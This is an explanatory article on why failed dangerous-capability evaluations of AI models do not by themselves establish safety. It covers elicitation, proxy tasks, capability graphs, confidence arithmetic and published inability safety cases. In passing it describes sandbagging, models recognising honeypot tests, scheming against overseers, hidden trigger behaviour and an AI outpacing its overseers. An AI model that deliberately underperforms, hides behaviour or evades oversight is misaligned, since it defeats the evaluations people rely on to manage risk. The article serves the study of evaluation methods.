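# Inferring Safety from Negative Results in AI Evaluations

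## Negative results and the claims drawn from them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Often the system does not do what the testers were looking for. Developers and governments then argue from this negative result that the system lacks the ability, or that the developer can safely release it. People argue similarly from tests of conduct in which testers look for deceptive behaviour and find none. Both arguments depend on assumptions that the test results do not establish.

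Many of these arguments appear in model reports, also called system cards, in which developers report their safety testing of a new model. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), publishing this testing builds public trust by providing evidence for safety claims, and it lets outsiders scrutinise the methods.

In these tests, failure is the reassuring outcome. A model "fails" when the ability or behaviour sought does not appear, whatever the reason. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked a tool, refused the request or underperformed on purpose, or the scoring software may have missed a correct answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a harmless example. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy that served the customer better than the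 expected answer, and the test counted the run as a failure.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output. Anthropic uses "task" for a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, "trial" for each attempt at it, and "suite" for a collection of tasks that measures a particular capability or behaviour. Testers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

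The harness is the software around the model in a test: its tools, memory, time limits and scoring. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Even the rule for counting attempts can change the score a great deal. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, writes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

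Testers usually cannot test the harm itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and subject to legal and ethical limits. Testers therefore use a proxy task, which is a safer or simpler substitute for the dangerous one. For example, questions about troubleshooting laboratory work stand in for making a pathogen, and hacking puzzles stand in for attacks on real networks.

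Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it commit to eliciting a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could.

A system's capabilities are what it can do under some realistic way of using it, and its propensities are what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, based an early case for safety testing on this distinction, proposing evaluations both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for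 extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its aims are bad. This rule helps explain why negative capability results became so valuable to developers, who have much less to prove about a model's propensities if it cannot do the harm at all. Propensities are also harder to measure, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes to the lack of a formal model of propensity comparable to the established models of ability and task difficulty.

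The phrase "trigger test" covers two unrelated things. One is a threshold test, in which a positive result leads to further testing or stronger safeguards. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, under which the company runs in-depth tests with more elicitation if preliminary tests cannot rule out proficiency in a hazardous ability. If the threshold test is negative, the later tests may never take place. The other is a trigger search, an attempt to find an input, such as a particular phrase, that sets off behaviour the model otherwise hides. If the search finds nothing, a trigger may still exist among the inputs that nobody tried.

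### The asymmetry between success and failure

A model's success on a task supports a stronger conclusion than its failure does. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe success as setting a lower bound on capability. The developer knows that the model can do at least that much, and that safeguards have to cover at least that much. Failure, they argue, sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best that the model can do.

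A model has an ability if it succeeds under at least one realistic combination of prompt, tools, extra training and number of attempts. It lacks the ability only if it fails under every such combination. A single genuine success therefore shows that the model has the ability, while a failed run counts against only one of a very large number of combinations.

Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the point with CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, errors in which a program writes past the memory reserved for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Treating 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have understated it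 by a factor of twenty. This case shows that a model with a low published score can have high ability, though one case doesn't establish how often testers miss by that much. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still pick up the missing skill from material in its prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people. In that case, testers need to find only what an attacker could find, so a negative result can count as evidence of safety if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Access to fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), or to versions without safety training, can give them that advantage, as long as nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet the condition. They see no comparable exception for a system acting on its own, since it might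 use abilities that no tester had discovered.

The same asymmetry holds for propensity. Testers sometimes set up a "honeypot", a situation in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. Bad behaviour there is stronger evidence of a bad tendency than good behaviour is of a good one, because the model may have recognised the test. Forecasts have a similar weakness. Developers look for a precursor capability, an ability they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and take its absence as a sign that they can safely continue training for some time. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two abilities might appear at the same time, or so close together that the dangerous one arrives before the next scheduled test.

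Negative results can still be useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that when a harm is common enough, a test series with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than one observed harm. This conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it appears to, because the calculation concerns how often a harm occurs under a given testing procedure. Like them, Kaur finds that a null result provides almost no information about whether a model could produce a rare harm under any procedure at all.

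### Four claims from one set of failures

Much confusion about negative results comes from sliding between claims of different strength. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in 2024, provides a convenient example. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 "capture the flag" tasks, competition puzzles in which the player must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The harness gave the model a standard set of hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. As the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records, with 10 attempts at each task the model completed 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. From the collegiate result a reader might draw any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

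1. GPT-4o failed the collegiate tasks in these runs.
2. GPT-4o would fail similar tasks under similar conditions.
3. GPT-4o lacks the ability to hack at that level.
4. GPT-4o is safe to deploy.

Even a bare report that a model failed is accurate only if the tasks and the scoring worked. Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, and recommends keeping a known solution for each task to prove it can be solved. GPT-4o's successes on the high-school tasks suggest that the harness as a whole worked, but they do not show that each collegiate task did. Scoring can also wrongly count failures as successes, so a lower bound on capability depends on someone checking the successes too. In a separate test of GPT-4o's autonomy, a few runs passed the automated grader, but OpenAI's staff read them and found that the model had not done the underlying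 job.

Extending the result from the recorded runs to similar tasks requires assuming that the tested tasks were a fair sample of the wider class and that there were enough of them. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of prediction within a standard test set, where a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly should do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real-world tasks do not come from such a set. The prediction also holds only for the conditions of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

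The claim that GPT-4o lacks the ability assumes that these tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A test measures performance. OpenAI reports that in the failed runs the model often chose a reasonable first strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but it also failed to change course, missed key insights, or printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. Missed insights look like a limit of the model's competence, but better software might keep the context window from filling up. The claim also assumes that the model tried to succeed, since a model that held back on purpose could fail in the same ways.

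Whether a model is safe to deploy depends on the world as well as the model. A missing ability supports a claim of safety only if the model still lacks it after users add their own tools and training, and either every route to unacceptable harm requires that ability or other evidence covers the remaining routes. OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion from the hacking result. Its advisory group recommended rating the model low risk for cybersecurity and borderline medium risk for persuasion. Under OpenAI's rules, the highest category sets the overall rating, so the model was rated medium overall.

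Sometimes the conclusion concerns a different ability from the one tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about the beliefs of others. The model performed weakly on agent tasks, where it had to act on such reasoning, and Apollo concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming (gaming its overseers in pursuit of a goal). This inference holds only if scheming requires the abilities Apollo tested. OpenAI's system card also describes the elicitation effort on the agent tasks as modest, so the results may understate those abilities.

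### From low scores to reported thresholds

For some time, the difference between failing a test and being safe got little attention because models failed so often. In *Gemini* (2023), the first technical report on its Gemini models, Google described its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system. The models solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning was that a model that could not do well on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. Meanwhile, twelve companies had published policies linking tests for severe risks to safeguards by March 2025,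 according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Scores then rose quickly. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted to Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", meaning arguments that a system is safe because it lacks an ability needed to cause serious harm. Scores on hacking tests rose too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dropped the high-school tasks, of which GPT-4o had solved 19%, because they were too easy to be very informative about risk.

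Stein-Perlman (2025) reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that until about May 2025, AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and pointed to safeguards instead. In cybersecurity, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but that the model's cyber abilities had risen enough for Google to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. OpenAI first classified a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

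Developers still rely on negative results for the models and abilities they place below a threshold, but with less margin for error than before. If a test somewhat understates a model's ability, the error may not change the conclusion about a weak model, but it can decide whether a developer applies stronger safeguards to a model near the threshold. Outsiders often cannot check these conclusions. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold, but, as Stein-Perlman objected, it did not explain how it had determined this.

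## When failing one test rules out another claim

When a system fails a test, the result is direct evidence only about the ability that testers looked for. Developers usually want to establish something further, such as that the system could not help anyone carry out an attack. This is a dependent claim, a safety claim that rests on the result of a test of something else. Apollo's conclusion about GPT-4o and scheming is an example. A dependent claim needs premises that connect the harm to the ability and the ability to the test.

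### Valid and invalid forms of the argument

A negative result rules out a harm when an argument of this form has true premises:

1. Causing the harm requires ability A.
2. A system with ability A would pass test T.
3. This system failed test T.
4. Therefore this system lacks A and cannot cause the harm.

The argument uses *modus tollens*, the rule that if one statement implies another, and the second is false, then the first is false too. The rule is used twice, first to conclude from the failed test that the model lacks the ability, and then to conclude from the missing ability that the harm is impossible.

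Statement 1 is the necessity premise and statement 2 is the detection premise. The necessity premise is about how the harm comes about, so it can be false however good the test is. The detection premise is about the test, and it can be false even if A is necessary, because the testers left out a useful tool or the model held back on purpose. Suppose the harm is the production of a pathogen and A is skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. A biologist can judge whether a novice might manage without a model that has this skill, perhaps by hiring a technician instead, but judging whether a written quiz would reveal the skill takes someone who knows how models behave in tests.

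The invalid form looks similar:

1. A system that passes test T is dangerous.
2. This system failed test T.
3. Therefore this system is not dangerous.

Failing a test shows that a system can't do harm if any system able to do harm would pass. If we know only that passing implies danger, inferring safety from a failure is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, a system that broke into a well-defended bank during a test would certainly be dangerous, but one that failed to do so might still break into a badly defended hospital.

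Ruling out danger and establishing it require different tests. A test can rule out danger only if it is easy enough that every dangerous system passes, so some harmless systems will probably pass too. To establish danger, a test must be hard enough that only dangerous systems pass, which means some dangerous systems will probably fail. One test can do both only if the systems that pass are exactly the dangerous ones. When models improve enough to pass the easy tests, as they did with the high-school hacking tasks that OpenAI dropped, developers turn to harder ones. The harder tests are better at telling strong models apart, but failing them rules out less.

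Published reports often don't make clear which form of the argument the developer intends. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman writes that companies usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety, even though the models' results often look strong. A score followed by a reassuring conclusion could be either the valid argument with its premises left out or the fallacy.

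### The capability graph

Few serious harms depend on one ability alone. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, represent the dependencies with a capability graph, a diagram of which abilities a harmful outcome requires and how they depend on one another. The paper sketches how a developer could build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their view, most evaluations of dangerous capabilities follow a procedure with four steps:

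1. Work out how the system could lead to harm, and draw the result as a graph. Each node is an ability, and each arrow shows that one ability depends on or influences another. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.
2. Design tasks that measure one or more of these abilities.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task.
4. Combine these figures into an overall probability that the model has the ability at the top of the graph, the one that would lead directly to the harm.

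Testers need not assign a probability of zero after a complete failure in the third step. They can break a hard task into parts and use performance on those parts to estimate the chance of success on the whole, though Balesni and colleagues cite a published critique of one such method. They also say that evaluators usually neither draw the graph nor assign explicit probabilities. An outsider then has no stated necessity premise to examine.

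An evaluator can also fill in a node without running a test. Balesni and colleagues give the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. Nobody understands current models well enough to argue this way about the abilities that matter to catastrophic harm, so developers rely on tests.

### Required abilities and alternative routes

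The arrows in a graph alone do not show whether an outcome needs all of the abilities that lead to it or only one of them. A negative result for one ability can rule out the outcome only if the outcome needs all of them.

Suppose stealing data from a company's network requires three abilities: getting in, moving from the first machine to the ones that hold the data, and copying the data out unnoticed. A system that cannot move between machines cannot carry out the theft by itself, however good it is at the other two. One well-supported negative result is therefore enough to rule out theft by the system alone, and testers can choose whichever ability is easiest to test reliably.

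An attacker, however, can get in by several routes, such as exploiting a flaw in the company's software, tricking an employee into revealing a password, or using a password from an earlier leak. A system that fails at exploiting software could still try the other two. To show that it cannot get in, testers need a negative result for every route, including any they have not thought of.

Published arguments have both structures. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind argued that severe harm from scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), so the lack of either would be enough to rule it out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a cyber misuse case with alternative routes to harm. The case's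 main claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on the claims that the system would give no extra help to attackers using conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Both have to be true because an attacker could use either route.

Probabilities also combine differently in the two structures. Suppose testers give the system a 10% chance of being able to use one route in, 20% for another and 30% for the last. If these chances are independent, the system has about a 50% chance of being able to use at least one, even though each route alone looks unlikely. If the outcome instead requires three abilities, each with a 30% chance, multiplying the chances gives less than 3%. That figure is too low if the abilities tend to occur together, as they may when general improvements in a model raise many skills. If a system with one of the abilities always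 has the other two, the chance is 30%, and multiplying understates it by a factor of about eleven.

### When a person or a tool supplies the missing step

A harm can require an ability without requiring the AI system to have it. Stealing the data requires somebody to get into the network, but a criminal who already has a password needs the system only for the remaining steps. The system's lack of an ability therefore prevents the harm only if nobody else involved can supply that ability.

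*A Logic of Inability* (2026) formalizes this point with a logical notation for what a group of agents cannot bring about. In this notation, one formula expresses that a system cannot guarantee a harmful outcome. The paper warns against reading this formula as a complete guarantee of safety, because harm may still occur under some combinations of the system's actions and those of others. For example, if a safe has two locks and two people each hold one key, neither can open it alone, but together they can. The paper also distinguishes a system's inability to guarantee a harm from another party's ability to prevent it, so establishing the first does not establish the second.

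People can also supply a missing ability by changing the model. Balesni and colleagues consider a model that could not come up with a plan for covert sabotage, such as inserting vulnerabilities into critical software. A malicious person, or another AI system, might fine-tune it to carry out such a plan anyway. They suggest that a developer could respond by showing that its security had kept anyone from tampering with the training data, that the model could not do the harm even after such fine-tuning, or that safeguards would catch the behaviour during deployment. Only the second response is an inability argument. The others rely on security and monitoring, which need a different kind of evidence.

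An inability argument based on a lack of tools can hold in a narrow deployment setting and fail in a wider one. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if a company deployed it only to classify inputs, with no space to write out intermediate reasoning. They add that such arguments become harder to make as systems grow more autonomous, because a more autonomous system might obtain tools that its deployer never meant it to have.

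For misuse, a more careful necessity premise is that the harm requires the model to contribute A, given everything else the attacker has. Testing the model alone is a poor check on this premise. Developers' "human uplift" studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it, are a better one. Their results apply to the kind of person studied. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the leading companies said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, but not states, to create biological weapons. One possible reason is that a state can employ its own experts, so it has less to gain from the model's knowledge. A state might still gain in other ways. Barnett and Thiergart think sophisticated attackers may find it easier to act directly than to invest in drawing abilities out of a model. They think this could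 change if a model offered new abilities or let attackers automate an attack at scale, even at below human skill.

### The assumptions behind the two premises

Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions that an inability argument based on capability tests must satisfy. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three for tests of existing models and others for forecasts about future models. The table matches each assumption with the premise it mainly supports.

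| Assumption | What has to be true | Premise protected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete capability set (Balesni and colleagues) | The graph contains every ability through which the system could cause harm in the given setting | Necessity |
| Complete task suite (Balesni and colleagues) | The tasks cover every ability in the graph, or failure on the existing tasks strongly predicts failure on the missing ones | Detection |
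| Relevant tasks (Balesni and colleagues) | Performance on the tasks reliably predicts behaviour in real use, given similar elicitation | Detection |
| Sufficient elicitation (Balesni and colleagues) | Testers bring out something close to the system's best performance, or know how to estimate it from what they observe | Detection |
| Comprehensive threat modelling (Barnett and Thiergart) | Evaluators have considered every route by which the system could cause harm | Necessity |
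| Valid proxy tasks (Barnett and Thiergart) | A system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task | Necessity |
| Adequate elicitation (Barnett and Thiergart) | Evaluators bring out the system's full abilities | Detection |

The lists treat proxy tasks differently. For Barnett and Thiergart, ability A is the ability to do the proxy task, so the proxy is valid only if that ability is necessary for the harm. In Balesni and colleagues' scheme, the task measures an ability that appears separately in the graph, so a badly chosen task is a failure of detection. In both cases, the objection to a poor proxy is that a system could do the harm and still fail the task.

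If the graph leaves out an ability that the harm requires, the system looks more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. Leaving out an alternative route to the harm is a more serious gap because it makes the system look safer than it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records one possible omission of this kind as an unresolved objection to a safety case: an AI system might cause harm without stealth by acting faster than its overseers could respond. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but they say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that it is complete.

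A complete task suite also matters more when a harm can come about by many routes, because a model might cause it through any route left untested. If a harm instead requires several abilities together, one reliable negative result would rule it out, and testers could leave the other abilities untested. Balesni and colleagues note that developing a test for every ability takes a great deal of time and money. The alternative is to infer a weakness in one ability from a weakness in a related one, but they caution that the connection is often not straightforward.

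Relevant test tasks are hard to design when the real activity takes a long time or involves people and large computer systems. Some abilities might appear only once a widely deployed system interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems. Balesni and colleagues consider this an inherent limitation of testing and expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as systems take on more complex tasks. Larger, more varied sets of tasks would help, as would scrutiny by outside experts.

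They recommend eliciting capabilities with the best available scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the system's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct solutions where testers have them. More thorough elicitation costs more, and a standard that is adequate this year may not be next year, because elicitation techniques improve quickly. This assumption also covers sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation.

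### Misuse and autonomous systems

Barnett and Thiergart think all three of their assumptions might be justifiable when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to match human attackers at finding and understanding routes to harm and at eliciting the model's capabilities.

None of this applies to a system acting on its own. Such a system might notice routes that humans have missed, or do a dangerous task in a way no human would, one that requires no skill at the proxy task. Evaluators would also have to elicit abilities close to the system's true limit. In their follow-up paper, Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that humans would not. They conclude that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that proxies are valid and elicitation is full for autonomous systems.

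On misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say only that a justification might be possible, and they expect difficulty with attackers who have the resources of a state. Evaluators would then have to match the skill of an opponent whose abilities are largely classified, so they could not easily tell whether they had succeeded.

Their argument about autonomous systems shows that a tested system could have an unknown route to harm, but not how likely this is, which surely depends on the system. A model that fails at elementary tasks in every area tested is unlikely to discover an unknown way to cause a catastrophe. The objection is stronger for a system that matches or exceeds human experts in some areas, because testers have less reason to think they would anticipate its methods. Balesni and colleagues likewise expect inability arguments to become harder to make as systems take on more complex tasks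 and become capable of sandbagging.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so this rule could halt work on any model for which autonomy is a serious risk, whatever its test scores. They still favour running the tests, which can provide useful information even when they do not establish safety.

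### How doubts add up

Developers are rarely certain of either premise. Suppose they are 90% confident that a system lacks A and 95% confident that the harm requires A. The argument can fail if the system has A (a 10% chance) or if the harm does not require A (a 5% chance). The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 15%, so the premises guarantee only 85% confidence in the conclusion.

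In general, the guaranteed confidence is 100% minus the sum of the doubts, however the doubts are related. Four premises at 95% each leave four doubts of 5%, so they guarantee only 80%. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the confidence levels gives slightly higher figures of 85.5% for the two premises and about 81.5% for the four. The probability that the system is harmless could be higher still, since it might be unable to do the harm for a reason outside the argument. But a developer who relies on the argument can claim only the confidence that its premises support.

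Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to a small part of the cyber misuse case, with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They suspect that such levels would be very hard to reach, particularly where a component involves a judgement about uncertain future events, and that a complete safety case would be harder still.

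Additional independent arguments for the same conclusion could increase confidence in it. If two arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and their failures are independent, both fail only 4% of the time. In practice, the same team may have done the elicitation for both, so a single mistake could undermine both. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the guaranteed chance that at least one argument is sound remains 80%. Barrett and colleagues also suggest making a weaker claim with more confidence. A developer might claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated limit, rather than that the system poses no cyber risk.

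The starting probabilities in all of these calculations are doubtful. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of producing them would very likely be miscalibrated. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with language models in a structured forecasting exercise, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them correct. Even with rough estimates, the arithmetic helps to find the weakest premise and check whether several fairly confident judgements justify a very confident conclusion.

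### When support does not pass along the chain

The calculations so far assume that the harm probably requires A. Often a developer knows only that failing the test makes it more likely that the system lacks A, and that lacking A makes the system less likely to be able to do the harm. These two facts do not imply that failing the test makes the system less likely to be able to do the harm.

The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this problem in 2009, using fossils as his main example. A fossil with features midway between those of two living species is evidence that an intermediate organism existed, and that organism's existence is evidence that the species share an ancestor. The fossil is then evidence of shared ancestry if it bears on ancestry only by showing that the organism existed. Without a condition of this kind, it might not be. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives an everyday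 example. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely than others to be well paid, but it does not follow that academic philosophers are more likely than others to be well paid.

The same thing can happen with AI tests. For example, 100 systems might take a test of writing exploit code, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. During the test, they don't have access to any outside tools they would have in real use.

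| Systems | Number | Test result | Unable to break into a network in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot write exploit code, even with tools | 40 | Fail | 30 |
| Can write it, but only with their usual tools | 20 | Fail | 0 |
| Can write it without tools | 40 | Pass | 20 |

Before the test, a randomly chosen system has a 40% chance of lacking the ability to write exploit code. If it fails, the chance rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%. Lacking the ability is also evidence of safety, because 75% of the systems without it are unable to break in, compared with 50% of all the systems. Yet only 30 of the 60 systems that failed the test are unable to break in. That is also 50%, so failing the test provides no evidence about whether a system can break in.

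The chain breaks because a failure carries information about the harm that does not pass through the ability. Among the systems that can write exploit code, the ones that fail are those with powerful tools, and all of them can break in. Philosophers say that the ability would "screen off" the test result from the harm if, once someone knew whether the system had the ability, learning the result would tell them nothing more about the harm. When this condition holds, support does pass along the chain, and its size is easy to calculate. Write F for failing the test, N for lacking the ability and I for being unable to do the harm:

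P(I given F) − P(I) = [P(N given F) − P(N)] × [P(I given N) − P(I given not N)]

The first bracket is how much the failure raises the probability that the ability is missing. In the example, this is 67% minus 40%, or about 27 percentage points. The second bracket is how much the ability affects the harm, which is 75% minus 33%, or about 42 points. If the condition had held, the failure would have raised the probability that the system cannot break in by about 11 points, from 50% to 61%.

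Even then, the test result supports the conclusion less than it supports the claim about the ability, because the second bracket is smaller than one unless the ability alone determines whether the conclusion is true. Shogenji and Roche (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Dwindling Confirmation*. Under screening off, support weakens as the chain gets longer, on any measure of support that meets one modest condition. A developer who reasons from a quiz to a laboratory skill, and from the skill to a weapon, should therefore be less confident about the weapon than the quiz result alone would suggest.

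Testers can check for this problem by finding out why a system failed. Sober argues for using the most specific available description of an observation, because it can support a different conclusion than a vague one. Failing to find an intermediate fossil counts against common ancestry, at least slightly, but finding particular fossils that are not intermediate may not. In the example, knowing only that a system failed leaves the chance that it cannot break in at 50%. If the records show that it failed because its usual tools were missing, it is probably one of the twenty systems that can all break in.

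## Two published safety arguments built on inability

Two published inability arguments are detailed enough to analyze premise by premise. One is a template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The other is Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. An outside team reviewed that argument in 2026.

### Where inability fits among safety cases

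*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now also write them for aircraft, railways and healthcare. A safety case covers one application in one operating environment, and engineers keep it up to date until they retire the system. A developer that gives a model new tools or opens it to new users may therefore need a new case, even if the model has not changed.

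Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments available to AI developers into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures in place to stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
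- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe.

An inability argument has to hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, whereas a control argument may rely on monitoring and restricted access. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move on to other kinds of argument as systems became more powerful.

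*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, sketched a case that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. It divided this claim into "red lines", or abilities that the system must not have. The paper did not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

The standard inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe rests on proxy tasks that the system fails even after fine-tuning. It also assumes that the system will remain incapable throughout deployment, even if it learns or people modify it. Like Barnett and Thiergart, Clymer and colleagues want testers to match attackers at finding harmful strategies, but they think it could be hard to justify a claim that testers do, because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any given task. A developer could argue that future scaffolding improvements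 will be small, or watch for improvements and test again.

### The cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The template is for a hypothetical system, so it gives the claims a developer would have to support but contains no test results. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute.

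A developer using the template starts with a broad claim and works down to claims specific enough to test. One path through it runs as follows:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, which use methods that people already know.
3. It cannot make a "technical non-expert" as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
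4. It does not exceed the apprentice's level on two sets of "capture the flag" puzzles, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
5. It did not exceed that level in particular test set-ups, and the testers did enough to bring out its abilities.

Every step down needs a supporting claim, for example, that the list of risks is complete or that the puzzles resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to the claims, meaning specific reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

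Goemans and colleagues put no numerical risk threshold in their top claim because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for these systems. They leave it to someone else to define "unacceptable", taking the system's benefits into account.

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every case because an attack either uses known methods or does not. But a developer cannot design tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a procedure for quickly taking the system offline. None of these measures shows inability, so even perfect test results would leave part of the top claim dependent on how the developer behaves later. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters. Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, particularly if the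 model is open source and people have already copied it. The developer also has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

A risk model in the template combines an attacker, a method and a target. Developers should look for all the unacceptable combinations but need to evaluate only the "easiest", which require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a system can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

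This saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for the system as for people. A system might give beginners poor guidance and still save an expert a lot of time, because the expert knows what to ask and can spot the mistakes. Under the template, developers should justify their choice of risk models, for example with outside validation. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some attack methods secret, in which case national cybersecurity authorities could help. The definition of uplift leaves another gap, because it counts only whether an attacker reaches the level of a more skilled one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also let attackers of the same skill attack more often or on a larger scale.

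**Thresholds based on people.** A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while a cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. To set the threshold, testers need to know how such people would score on the puzzles with only internet search to help.

Experiments are the best way to find out, but Goemans and colleagues warn that participants may be less motivated than real attackers. If unmotivated apprentices set the threshold, it will be too low, which errs on the side of caution. But if unmotivated non-experts test the system, it will seem less helpful than it would be to a determined criminal. A developer under commercial pressure might also choose puzzles that the system does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities may not measure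 what a system can do when it combines the two.

**Test set-ups.** In an uplift experiment, people use the model through a chat window. But an attacker with technical skills could instead build an automated agent around the model, which might be more capable than the attacker working with the model directly. A negative result from the chat experiment does not rule this out, so the template also calls for automated tests.

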